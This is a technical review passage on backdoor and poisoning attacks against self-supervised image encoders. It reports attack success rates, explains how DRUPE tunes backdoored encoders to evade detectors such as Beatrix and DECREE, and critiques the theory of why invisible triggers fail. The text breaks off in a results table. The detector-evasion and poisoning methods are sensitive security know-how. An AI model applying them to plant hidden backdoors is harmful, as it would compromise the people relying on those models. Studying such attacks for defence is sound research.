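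|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.8% | 98.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.5% | 99.1% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 98.5% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.7% | 95.0% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.1% | 97.6% | 55.4% | 65.6% |

Neither training set has a class for traffic signs or digits, yet the attack worked about as well on them as on ordinary photographs. The baseline attack success rate on SVHN is high partly because the target, "one", is the dataset's most common digit. Accuracy on SVHN rose by about ten points, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra fine-tuning happened to improve the features for its cluttered images.

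The attacker doesn't need the original training data either. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 unlabelled pictures of food to backdoor the CIFAR-10 encoder, the ASR was still 98.2% on STL-10, 93.3% on GTSRB and 84.8% on SVHN. They also put backdoors into two published encoders, Google's ImageNet encoder and the one from OpenAI's image-text model CLIP, and the ASR was at least 98.9% on every task they tried. One encoder can carry several backdoors. With three differently coloured squares as triggers, each aimed at a different downstream task, the ASRs were between 93% and 100%.

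### Why this attacker is stronger than a poisoner

The attacker's main advantage is choosing which vectors the training pulls together. Chen, Gui and colleagues showed that even an ordinary contrastive loss plants an almost perfect backdoor when given the right pairs directly. BadEncoder replaces the contrastive loss altogether, so no uniformity pressure pushes triggered images away from the reference truck.

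The attacker can also test the backdoor by measuring the features of triggered images and building trial classifiers, then start again if the result is poor. A poisoner, who only releases images, may never learn how they affected an encoder. *L*₂ also directly protects clean accuracy, which a poisoner has no direct way to do.

A poisoner can reach more people, though, because poisoned images could end up in an encoder from a company that everyone trusts. BadEncoder only harms people who take their encoder from an untrusted source. Newer attacks of this type have the same limit, which *DSBA* (2026) states explicitly.

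### What stays outside the attacker's control

The attack's success depends on how the downstream classifier labels the reference input. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks from the web. The attack success rate was 99.7% with the first, but only 11.6% with the second and 0.2% with the third, because the classifier mislabeled those two. Using all three together gave a rate of 99.2%, so one correctly labeled reference among several seems to be enough.

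The trigger therefore makes the encoder represent an image as if it were similar to this photograph, and the predicted class depends on how the classifier labels the photograph. An ASR of 0.2% is far below the 10% floor, which suggests that the trigger was still changing predictions, but to a class other than the attacker's target.

This may explain a failed replication. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, ran the published BadEncoder code and also measured an ASR of 0.2% with an STL-10 encoder and a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with Jia and colleagues' 98.5%. They concluded that the attack is unstable across datasets. A misread reference would produce the same number, but they didn't test for one.

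All the results above come from frozen encoders, but the user may also retrain the encoder itself. When Sha, He and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the ASR on STL-10 fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after one pass through the data. This protects well against BadEncoder, but not against every attack. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that survive full fine-tuning when the attacker anticipates the downstream task.

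### DRUPE: making triggered images look ordinary to a detector

BadEncoder pulls every triggered image towards the same few reference inputs in feature space. Tao, Wang and colleagues measured this effect on a BadEncoder model in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024). Pairs of triggered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for pairs of clean images. The triggered images also lay outside the region that clean images occupy, and the distance between the two sets was 14 times the distance between two random sets of clean images.

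Their own attack, DRUPE, keeps BadEncoder's basic aims and adds losses against both symptoms. To bring triggered images into the clean region, it reduces the sliced Wasserstein distance between their vectors and those of clean images. DRUPE computes this distance by projecting both sets of vectors onto many random directions. Each projection turns the two sets into two lists of numbers, and DRUPE measures how far apart the lists are. It then combines the results into one distance, *d*.

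The encoder can reduce the distance *d* between triggered and clean images just by shrinking all its features. If the triggered images are 10 units from the clean ones and the clean ones have a spread of 1, halving every vector cuts the distance to 5 but also halves the spread, so the triggered images are no harder to tell apart from the clean ones. DRUPE therefore minimises *d*/*σ*, where *σ* is the spread of the clean features. This ratio stays at 10 in the example.

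To stop triggered images from clustering, DRUPE makes many cropped and recoloured copies of each reference input. The copies roughly represent the whole target class, which the attacker can't see. One loss keeps the copies' features close to those the clean encoder produces, and another pushes copies of different references apart. Training then moves each triggered image's features towards those of the nearest copy, while another loss pushes triggered images apart.

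### DRUPE's own tests against detectors

Tao and colleagues compared DRUPE with BadEncoder and with WB, which they adapted from an attack on supervised learning and which reduces the distance but not the clustering. They also ran two detectors. Beatrix flags individual inputs with unusual features, and DECREE flags encoders in which a small patch makes many images' features alike. The first four rows are averages over encoders trained on three datasets. The Beatrix row is for a CIFAR-10 encoder.

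| Measure | BadEncoder | WB | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 99.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Clean accuracy without SVHN (clean encoder: 82.3%) | 82.4% | 80.7% | 81.5% |
| Similarity between triggered images (clean images: about 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Distance from clean images, divided by their spread | 12.27 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Triggered images that Beatrix flags | 98.7% | 12.1% | 8.0% |
| Backdoored encoders that DECREE flags | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

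Beatrix also flagged about 5% of clean images, so 8% is barely better than chance. The results for WB show why DRUPE needs both kinds of loss. WB moved the triggered images close enough to the clean ones to evade Beatrix, but they remained tightly clustered, and DECREE detected every encoder.

Excluding SVHN, DRUPE's encoders were about 0.8 points less accurate than clean ones, a difference that a user would hardly notice without a clean encoder for comparison. Tao and colleagues' overall averages don't show this drop because accuracy on SVHN again rises sharply with any of the attacks.

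Tao and colleagues also considered defenders who know how DRUPE works. With three reference inputs, the triggered images fall into roughly three groups, and DECREE could succeed if all the images it used happened to come from one group. They assumed it needs 15 such images and calculated the chance of drawing them at random as (1/3)¹⁴, or about 2 in 10 million. Sorting clean images into three clusters first didn't help much, as the detector classified only about 60% of encoders correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

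The figure of 2 in 10 million seems too low, however. In another of their tests, DECREE caught 9 of 10 DRUPE encoders when only 80% of the images came from one group. If that also holds for sets of 15, the defender needs 12 images from the same group, which happens in about one of every 1,200 random draws. A defender could make that many attempts, though repeated scans would produce more false alarms on clean encoders.

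Retraining the whole network also weakens DRUPE. On STL-10, its ASR fell from 96.7% to 48.6%, which still leaves a usable backdoor. Tao and colleagues argue that few users can afford to retrain a very large encoder. The conference's reviewers were concerned that most of the experiments used SimCLR and ResNets, which were already somewhat dated. In a smaller test on a vision transformer trained with Mugs, a newer method, DRUPE's ASR was 84%.

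### Detectors since DRUPE

DRUPE makes the features of triggered images look ordinary, but they still don't match what the images show. A picture of a cat with the trigger has the features of a truck, for example. No attack of this kind can avoid this mismatch. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) exploits it by training a decoder to rebuild each image from its feature vector and a few small patches of the original. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the input, the detector flags the input. Given one triggered and one clean image, the detector rated the triggered one as more suspicious 99.7% of the time for DRUPE and 98.1% for BadEncoder.

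Hou and colleagues also provide independent evidence that both attacks work. With clean downstream training data, they measured ASRs of 99.9% for BadEncoder and 96.3% for DRUPE. Clean accuracy was four to five points lower than with their backdoor-free encoder, a larger loss than the original papers reported for either attack.

Detectors that examine the finished classifier have been less successful. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), an existing detector had a detection rate of 4% on classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, and an improved version had a rate of 60%. The test used only five classifiers, with five runs on each. BadEncoder and DRUPE remain common test cases for new detectors, including *BackdoorIDS* (2026).

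DRUPE hides triggered images only in feature space, and the trigger is still a visible patch in the image itself. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that BadEncoder is much less effective with invisible triggers taken from supervised learning.

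## Why do triggers that are invisible in supervised learning lose their effect here?

In supervised learning, a trigger can work even if a person looking at the image would probably miss it. Researchers have tried several such triggers on self-supervised encoders. Most had little or no effect, though the reasons for this are less settled.

### Three triggers that work with labels

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image very slightly. The attacker lays a coarse grid of points over the image, moves each point a small random distance, and spreads the movement smoothly over the pixels in between. The attacker reuses these movements for every image. On CIFAR-10, the trained classifier assigned 99.55% of the warped images to the target class and classified 94.15% of ordinary images correctly.

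Nguyen and Tran noticed that networks trained in the usual way learned pixel-level side effects of the warp instead of the warp itself. To prevent this, they added training images warped in other ways, with their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would activate the backdoor.

ISSBA, introduced in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), trains two networks together, one to hide a short string of text in an image while changing it as little as possible, and the other to read the string back. The hidden string is encoded as faint noise over the whole image, and the noise differs from image to image even when the string is the same. The attacker adds the string to 10% of the training images and gives them all the same label, such as "truck", and the classifier learns to connect the string with that label.

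Photo filters shift the colours of the whole picture. Two Instagram styles, Kelvin and Xpro2, are common test cases. The change is visible when the filtered copy is beside the original, but a filtered photograph raises no suspicion because people use filters all the time.

### The same triggers inside BadEncoder

In a CVPR 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the designers of CorruptEncoder) replaced the white square in BadEncoder, the training-control attack described above, with these triggers. They used ResNet-18 encoders trained with SimCLR and six pairs of training set and downstream task.

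The table gives their ASRs in per cent. The floor comes from *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023). *GhostEncoder* put a different hidden trigger on test images for the same six pairs and target classes, and measured how often classifiers built on clean encoders chose the target.

| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | Floor | WaNet | Kelvin filter | Xpro2 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
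| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 10.02 | 10.28 | 18.63 | 16.83 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 3.68 | 5.23 | 72.95 | 14.02 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 19.18 | 16.83 | 38.03 | 18.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 8.61 | 9.78 | 1.16 | 5.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 4.83 | 5.46 | 2.50 | 42.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 20.98 | 17.99 | 22.13 | 30.91 |
| Average | | 11.22 | 10.93 | 25.90 | 21.46 |

WaNet's average of 10.93% is no higher than the floor, so by this measure the warp had no effect. BadEncoder reported an average of about 98% on the same pairs with the white square. ISSBA did no better than WaNet. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Google's ImageNet encoder, where it averaged 11.03% over STL-10, GTSRB and SVHN. It also lowered the encoder's clean accuracy by about eight points.

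The filters' results varied widely across pairs of encoder and dataset. Kelvin reached 72.95% on traffic signs with the STL-10 encoder but 2.50% on the same signs with the CIFAR-10 encoder. On one pair it scored 1.16%, far below the floor, so the filter must have changed the classifier's answers to classes other than the target. A trigger borrowed from CTRL, the frequency-based attack by Li and colleagues, was just as inconsistent, reaching 97.95% on one pair but averaging 29.32%. These averages combine a few near-successes with many failures, and nobody seems to have explained why some pairs work and others don't.

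### Augmentation can destroy the trigger

The clearest evidence that augmentation can destroy a trigger comes from a visible patch. In the CIFAR-10 test mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues, who designed CTRL, compared a randomly placed patch with one fixed in a corner. These are the full ASRs from that test.

| Patch position | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
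| Always the lower right corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| No poisoning | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |

Two random crops rarely both contain the whole corner patch. In a 32 × 32 image with a 5 × 5 patch touching both edges of the corner, a 23 × 23 crop, which covers about half the area, can sit in 100 positions. Only one of them contains the whole patch, and 25 contain any of it. If the patch were in the centre, all 100 would contain the whole patch. Two independent crops would both contain the whole corner patch in one of every 10,000 pairs on average.

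A warp or a faint noise pattern covers the whole image, so every crop contains part of it, but other augmentations can still remove it. Suppose a trigger is only a colour shift and each view turns grey with probability 0.2, as in the standard recipes. The trigger then survives in both views with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, in exactly one view 32% of the time, and in neither 4% of the time.

A colour trigger survives grey conversion in both views of 64% of pairs. The 32% in which it survives in only one view work against the attacker, because pairs of this kind prevented a backdoor in Saha and colleagues' one-view test. Colour jitter makes this worse because it alters 80% of views. The chance that a view gets neither jitter nor grey conversion is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so the colours reach both views untouched in only 2.6% of pairs. That is a lower limit on the trigger's survival, since a colour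 shift may still be recognisable after jitter.

Blur does the same to fine patterns. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked SimSiam on ImageNet-100 with CTRL's trigger. The ASR was 35.62% without blur among the victim's augmentations and 1.04% with it, which is about chance level for 100 classes. They blurred half of all views. If every blur removed the trigger, it would survive in both views of 25% of pairs and in only one view of 50%, so pairs that teach the encoder to ignore the trigger would outnumber those useful to the attacker two to one.

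None of this can explain the BadEncoder results, because BadEncoder's three losses compare whole images rather than random views that could lose the trigger.

### Augmentation can imitate the trigger

Zhang and colleagues propose that even an undamaged trigger can fail if it looks like one of the augmentations, because the encoder has already learned to ignore such changes.

They support this with a theorem. Let *S* be the augmentation space, the set of alterations used in training, and let *F* be the encoder. Zhang and colleagues call the encoder perfectly trained if

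$$s\big(F(A_1(x)),\,F(A_2(x))\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and all } A_1, A_2 \text{ in } S$$

where *s* is a similarity that equals 1 only for identical features. The theorem states that nobody can inject a backdoor into such an encoder with a trigger *T* that belongs to *S*.

Because *T* is in *S*, the definition applies to it, so *F*(*T*(*x*)) = *F*(*A*(*x*)) for every augmentation *A*. The triggered image therefore has the same features as any ordinary augmented copy of that image, so the trigger can't produce the distinct features that a backdoor requires.

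One possible augmentation leaves the image unchanged, since a crop may keep the whole picture and the other alterations may not be applied. So *F*(*T*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*). Suppose the trigger is conversion to grey and the downstream classifier labels every grey picture a truck. The encoder gives a grey frog and a coloured frog the same representation, so the classifier must also label the coloured frog a truck. No way of training the classifier can make it respond to the trigger and still recognise frogs.

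### How far the theorem reaches

The proof is sound, but it covers less than the word "inject" suggests, because it assumes a perfectly invariant encoder and an attacker who controls training can remove that invariance. For example, an encoder could give every grey image the features of a truck and leave the features of coloured images unchanged. This encoder would satisfy all of BadEncoder's losses as long as the attacker's clean images were in colour. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because the encoder is no longer invariant to removing colour. The theorem fits poisoning better, because the victim's own training keeps enforcing the invariance while the encoder trains on the poisoned data.

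If fine-tuning fails to break the invariance, the encoder still gives a warped frog and an ordinary one the same vector *v*. One of BadEncoder's losses then pulls *v* towards the reference truck's vector, and another pulls it back towards the frog's old vector. With equal weights, their sum is lowest when *v* points halfway between the two. Every clean image moves towards the truck in the same way, so a classifier trained on the moved vectors can still mostly separate the classes, and it treats warped frogs as frogs. ASR would stay at the floor, and clean accuracy would fall slightly. That matches WaNet, which averaged 70.1% clean accuracy against 73.0% for clean encoders, and it may also explain ISSBA's larger drop.

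Real encoders are also never perfectly invariant. If imperfect invariance lets triggers through, better-trained encoders should be harder to attack with the same trigger. This seems to hold on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' encoders were about 80–82% accurate, and CTRL's ASR on them was 62–85%. Sun and colleagues trained encoders with about 90% accuracy, and the same attack reached only 24–35%. They attribute the difference to their better training. But on ImageNet-100, where their encoders were also much more accurate, CTRL's ASR was higher with two of the three methods. With SimCLR, for example, it was 46.6% rather than 20.4%. The two groups' experiments may have differed in other ways, such as image size, so this is weak evidence either way.

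Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover WaNet or ISSBA, because warping and hidden noise aren't in the augmentation space. Zhang and colleagues list the augmentations for the encoders they used: crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter and a 20% chance of conversion to greyscale. Random rotation has a probability of zero, and the list includes no warping or added noise.

Zhang and colleagues bridge this gap with the "learned augmentation space", which contains all the changes that a trained encoder treats as unimportant, whether or not it met them in training. They argue that this space is a loose version of the original one and covers most slight, invisible changes. This is plausible for warping, because cropping and resizing shift and stretch the picture, and a gentle warp does much the same in each small region. Nguyen and Tran reasoned similarly when they designed WaNet. They avoided simple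 stretches and changes of perspective because clean photographs taken from different angles already contain them. The side effects that their networks learned may also be less useful here. If these effects come from interpolating between pixels, resizing leaves similar traces in nearly every training view, so they no longer distinguish the poisoned images.

Still, filters did better than warps in the BadEncoder tests, averaging 25.90% and 21.46% against WaNet's 10.93%. Under the looser version, filters should fail more completely than warps, because they change colours, which the standard augmentations alter most heavily.

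### Do the overlapping features prove it?

To test the diagnosis directly, Zhang and colleagues took a SimCLR encoder and trained it to distinguish WaNet images from images altered by SimCLR's own augmentations, while keeping the features of clean images unchanged. The encoder struggled to do this, and the two groups overlapped heavily when their features were plotted with t-SNE, which represents long vectors as points on a page and generally places similar vectors close together. In a second set of plots, which follow the attack through 200 passes over the data, WaNet images stay mixed with clean ones to the end.

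The overlap is real, but it is little evidence of the cause. An encoder that barely reacts to a warp will place the warped frog near both the original and the augmented frog. The three would overlap whether the encoder had learned from its augmentations to ignore warps or the warp was too faint to detect. Separating these explanations would require training two encoders that differ in a single augmentation and attacking both with a trigger that matches it. Sun and colleagues' blur experiment comes closest, but in a poisoning attack blur both removes the trigger and teaches the encoder to ignore it.

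The trigger's faintness deserves more attention as an explanation. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) remarks that even in supervised learning, a backdoor hardly takes hold if the trigger changes the image too little. Labels can make up for a weak trigger, because training on thousands of mislabelled images pushes the network to find whatever distinguishes them. An encoder's ordinary training doesn't provide that pressure. Zhang and colleagues also changed more than the labels when they compared supervised and self-supervised learning. Their supervised classifiers learned from poisoned data, while their encoders had already finished training on clean data when the attack began.

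A stronger trigger from supervised learning can work. Sun and colleagues tried Narcissus, which adds a single pattern resembling the target class to every image, and let it change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, four times the limit for their own trigger. Its ASR was 73.0% with SimCLR and 58.6% with BYOL, but only 3.5% with SimSiam.

Better evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation comes from their own attack, INACTIVE, which trains its trigger to differ in colour from augmented images. When they removed that requirement, the ASR on three tasks dropped from 98–100% to 52–68%. Differing from the augmentations evidently helps, though the requirement probably also makes the trigger stronger. Even without it, the ASR was far above anything WaNet achieved, so overlap with the augmentations can't be the only obstacle.

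### Uniformity pushes poisoned images apart

Sun and colleagues also attribute the failure to uniformity, the other half of contrastive training. Suppose an attacker adds the same trigger to 500 images of trucks. Alignment helps the attacker, because the trigger appears in both views of each image and the encoder can use it to match them. But uniformity spreads the representations of different images apart. The more weight the encoder gives to the trigger, the more similar the representations of the 500 images become, and the more strongly the loss pushes them apart.

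In the InfoNCE loss, each negative pushes in proportion to its term, e^(*s*/*τ*). In a batch of 512 images with 1% poisoning, about five images carry the trigger. A view of one of them has 1,022 negatives, of which eight come from the other four poisoned images. Suppose those eight have similarity 0.9 and the rest 0.1. At a temperature of 0.2, which Sun and colleagues used for SimCLR, each of the eight pushes about 55 times as hard as an ordinary negative, and together they supply 30% of the total push. At a temperature of 0.5, they supply about 4%.

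Sun and colleagues tracked the alignment and uniformity losses of the poisoned images while SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10. They compared their own attack, BLTO, which optimises its trigger against a simulated victim, with CTRL and with the patch used by Saha and colleagues. With BLTO, the alignment loss was lower and the uniformity loss clearly higher, which means that the poisoned images stayed close together. BLTO also had the highest attack success rate, at 91.27%, compared with 32.18% for CTRL and 20.81% for the patch.

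This fits the argument, but any successful backdoor would give the same result, because triggered images that all land among the trucks are necessarily close together. Changing the temperature is a better test, because a higher temperature weakens the extra push between look-alikes. Sun and colleagues ran this test, but their paper appears to have swapped the results with those of another experiment, since it lists an ASR of 90.88% for an encoder with no backdoor. If the rows are swapped back, BLTO's ASR rises from 90.88% at a temperature of 0.1 to 96.84% at 0.8. The rise is in the expected direction but small. It might be larger for a trigger that had not been optimised to withstand the push.

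BYOL and SimSiam offer another check, because they use no negatives and so don't explicitly push images apart. If that push were the main obstacle, ordinary triggers should work better on these two methods. Li and colleagues found this for the randomly placed patch on CIFAR-10, with 33.2% for SimCLR, 46.2% for BYOL and 53.1% for SimSiam. Sun and colleagues found the reverse order, with 20.8% for SimCLR, 17.0% for BYOL and 12.9% for SimSiam. The vectors of BYOL and SimSiam still spread out, so a weaker form of the argument may hold, but the published numbers don't settle it.

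Like the destruction of the trigger, uniformity matters to poisoners and not to BadEncoder, which doesn't use the contrastive loss.

### GhostEncoder: hidden noise that did work

Wang and colleagues' GhostEncoder, however, reports success with nearly the same trigger as ISSBA. A steganographic network hides the same string in every image as faint noise that differs between images. The attacker then fine-tunes a clean encoder with BadEncoder's three losses, using these images in place of images with a white square.

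| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | ASR | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, GhostEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 96.57% | 76.14% | 76.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 65.19% | 81.84% | 64.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 24.41% | 61.72% | 55.98% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.28% | 87.36% | 84.97% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 67.16% | 76.83% | 70.54% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 27.82% | 54.72% | 50.62% |

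The attack clearly works on ordinary photographs. It works about two times in three on traffic signs, but with the CIFAR-10 encoder it also lowers clean accuracy there by 17 points, which a user might well notice. Its success rate on house numbers barely rises above the floor of 19–21%. The trigger may not be the only problem on house numbers. When Wang and colleagues ran BadEncoder with its usual white square on the STL-10 encoder, they got 23.37%, while the BadEncoder paper reported 97.6%.

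Zhang and colleagues' failed ISSBA test used the same basic attack, so the difference must lie in the details. There are several candidates:

| | GhostEncoder | ISSBA trigger in BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10 | Google's encoder, trained on ImageNet |
| Image size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Images for fine-tuning | 50,000 | about 12,800 |
| ASR on STL-10 | 96.57% | 9.97% |
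| ASR on GTSRB | 65.19% or 67.16% | 5.10% |
| ASR on SVHN | 24.41% or 27.82% | 18.03% |

The number of images affects ASR, at least for GhostEncoder. Its ASR on STL-10 was a little over 60% with a quarter of its usual 50,000 images and about 96% with half. But a shortage of images alone wouldn't reduce ASR to its minimum, and INACTIVE averaged 98.66% on Google's encoder with the same 12,800 images.

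The strength of the hidden noise is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues found that the attack depended on it, so they trained a steganographic network with stronger noise for STL-10 and one with weaker noise for GTSRB and SVHN. Zhang and colleagues describe no such adjustment for ISSBA. GhostEncoder's success on STL-10 may therefore come partly from a more noticeable trigger. Wang and colleagues print sample images and call the noise imperceptible, but they don't report how much the images differ from the originals, so it's hard to compare GhostEncoder and ISSBA fairly.

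In the GhostEncoder paper, Wang and colleagues also mixed ISSBA images into the encoder's training data, as a poisoner would, but the ASR was only 11.62%. They suggest that the encoder cannot link such faint noise to the target class without a target label or an obvious feature such as a patch. BadEncoder's losses provide that link directly, but they did not make every faint trigger work. When Wang and colleagues used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to mislead a network, in the same kind of training-control attack, the ASR was only 10.79%.

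## How does a trigger in the frequency domain survive augmentation?

The warps, hidden strings and photo filters described above all came from supervised learning. For their CTRL attack (released in 2022 and presented at ICCV in 2023), Li and colleagues instead looked for a faint trigger that would mostly survive random cropping and recolouring. They chose a regular ripple of colour across the whole image.

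Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and the discrete cosine transform calculates the strength of each. CTRL separates an image's brightness from its colour and strengthens a few waves in the colour channels, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. It then converts the result back to ordinary pixels. The attacker does this to pictures of the target class, such as trucks, and releases them. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) proposed a similar trigger a few months before CTRL and also tried it on self-supervised learning.

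### What the ripple survives

Unlike a patch in the corner, a ripple that covers the whole image appears in every crop. Enlarging a crop stretches the ripple but keeps its stripes regular. If the crop keeps at least 20% of the area, the stretch is at most a factor of 2.2. Mirroring doesn't remove the stripes, and colour jitter shifts the colours of the whole view, so the stripes still alternate.

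Converting an image to grey removes the trigger, because CTRL changes only colour and the conversion keeps only brightness, but most pairs of views are not converted. Blur can also remove the trigger, since averaging neighbouring pixels cancels out fine stripes. Li and colleagues trained their encoders without blur.

CTRL's colour trigger often works well, although a colour trigger should do badly if invisible triggers fail because they resemble augmentations, as Zhang and colleagues argue. CTRL may succeed because colour jitter changes a whole view in the same way and never produces stripes like the trigger's.

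### Why matching two views might tie the trigger to trucks

Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model. Let *x* be a picture of a truck, *r* the trigger and *x*\* the truck with the trigger added. They assume that the encoder *f* mixes the features of the two:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a stronger trigger has a larger *α*. A plus sign marks the other view of the same thing. Contrastive training raises the similarity of the two views of the poisoned truck, which expands to

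$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = \underbrace{(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)}_{\text{truck with truck}} + \underbrace{\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)}_{\text{trigger with trigger}} + \underbrace{\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]}_{\text{truck with trigger}}$$

The truck-with-truck term is ordinary contrastive learning. The trigger-with-trigger term rewards the encoder for representing the trigger the same way in both views, which is only possible if the trigger survives augmentation. The truck-with-trigger term creates the backdoor, because the encoder can increase it by moving the trigger's features closer to the truck's.

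From this model, Li and colleagues derive a minimum similarity between a triggered image of another class, such as a frog, and a clean truck. Besides the mixing rule, they need three assumptions:

- Two views of the poisoned truck have a similarity of at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is small.
- Augmentation doesn't change the trigger's features at all, so *f*(*r*) · *f*(*r*⁺) = 1.
- Uniformity has spread the images so well that a clean frog and a clean truck have a similarity of about 0 on average.

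The truck-with-truck and trigger-with-trigger similarities can't exceed 1. If the total is still at least 1 − *ε*, the truck-with-trigger term must supply the rest, which means that the similarity between truck and trigger is at least 1 − *ε*/(2*α*(1 − *α*)). In the triggered frog, the frog's own features contribute nothing on average, and the trigger contributes *α* times that similarity. The average similarity between the triggered frog and the truck is therefore at least

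$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With *ε* = 0.1, the minimums are:

| *α* | Trigger and truck | Triggered frog and truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

A weak trigger fails at test time even if the encoder has learned to connect it with trucks, because at *α* = 0.1 it makes up only a tenth of the frog's features. If the trigger is very strong, the problem occurs during training. At *α* = 0.95 the poisoned truck's features are almost entirely trigger, so the two views already match, and moving the trigger closer to trucks barely lowers the training loss.

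### How much the derivation proves

The expression is a lower bound on the similarity, so the actual similarity need not fall when the bound does. The assumption about augmentation is also false for CTRL's own trigger, because converting an image to greyscale erases the trigger.

A bigger problem is that the proof doesn't scale vectors to length 1 before comparing them, as contrastive losses do. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the features of truck and trigger are at right angles. Their mixture has length 0.71, so its dot product with an identical second view is only 0.5. Under the model's assumptions, the encoder must bring truck and trigger closer together to raise this to 0.9. With scaling, two identical mixtures have a similarity of 1 whatever the angle between truck and trigger, so the missing step accounts for much of the pull between them in the proof.

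A weaker version of the argument still holds, because two crops rarely contain truck and trigger in the same proportions. Suppose the truck and trigger directions are at right angles, and one view's features are 70% trigger while the other's are 30%. The views then have a cosine similarity of 0.72, which the encoder can raise by moving the truck and trigger directions closer together. This makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't justify treating the exact bound as a prediction.

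### The measured rise and fall

Li and colleagues tested the predicted shape on CIFAR-10 by varying the trigger's strength, using the same strength in the poisoned images and at test time. They measured how entangled triggered images were with target-class images, using a metric they call the entanglement ratio. For each of 1,000 triggered images, they found the 100 nearest neighbours in feature space among augmented copies of clean images and calculated the share that belonged to the target class.

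As the trigger got stronger, the ratio rose to 100% and then fell gradually to zero. The ASR followed the same course but began to fall later. Li and colleagues suggest that triggered images can move some distance from the truck images before they cross the downstream classifier's boundary for that class.

Under supervised learning, the ASR instead rose to about 100% and stayed there. In a separate supervised run with CTRL's trigger, the ASR was 100%, but a t-SNE plot showed the triggered images in a cluster far from the target class. A supervised network can give two distant clusters the same label, but an attack on an encoder works only while the triggered images stay near the trucks. The rise and fall of the ASR under self-supervised learning is better evidence for this account than the derivation.

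### Attack results and the stronger trigger at test time

With 1% of the training images poisoned, Li and colleagues measured these ASRs:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | Clean encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | 10–12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% | about 1% |
| ImageNet-100, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% | about 1.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the clean encoders'. The randomly placed patch did worse on all three datasets, reaching only 5.5–10.2% on ImageNet-100.

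These figures come from a trigger that was twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. The attacker can choose the two strengths separately, and Li and colleagues recommend a faint trigger for the poison, to avoid notice, and a stronger one for activation. They also report an ASR of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, but this required a test-time trigger five times as strong as the one in training. At equal strength, the ASR in that experiment was 36%, though they report 67% in another experiment for what seems to be the same setting.

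The paper's sample images show the trigger used for poisoning, which people would struggle to see. The trigger that works 99% of the time is a stronger ripple. The attacker uses it to activate the backdoor, which is when someone is most likely to be looking.

The ASR also depends heavily on the network and on which images are poisoned. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 85.3% for a ResNet-18 to 38.3% for the smaller ShuffleNet-V2, although Li and colleagues describe the attack as insensitive to the encoder. When they poisoned images from the centre of the target class instead of random ones, the ASR dropped to 57.1%, and when they chose images to cover the class evenly, it dropped to 31.2%.

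### Why other groups get different numbers

Three groups have since re-run CTRL on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Blur in training | Clean accuracy | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | no | 80–82% | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | not tested |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | no | 90–91% | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% | not tested |
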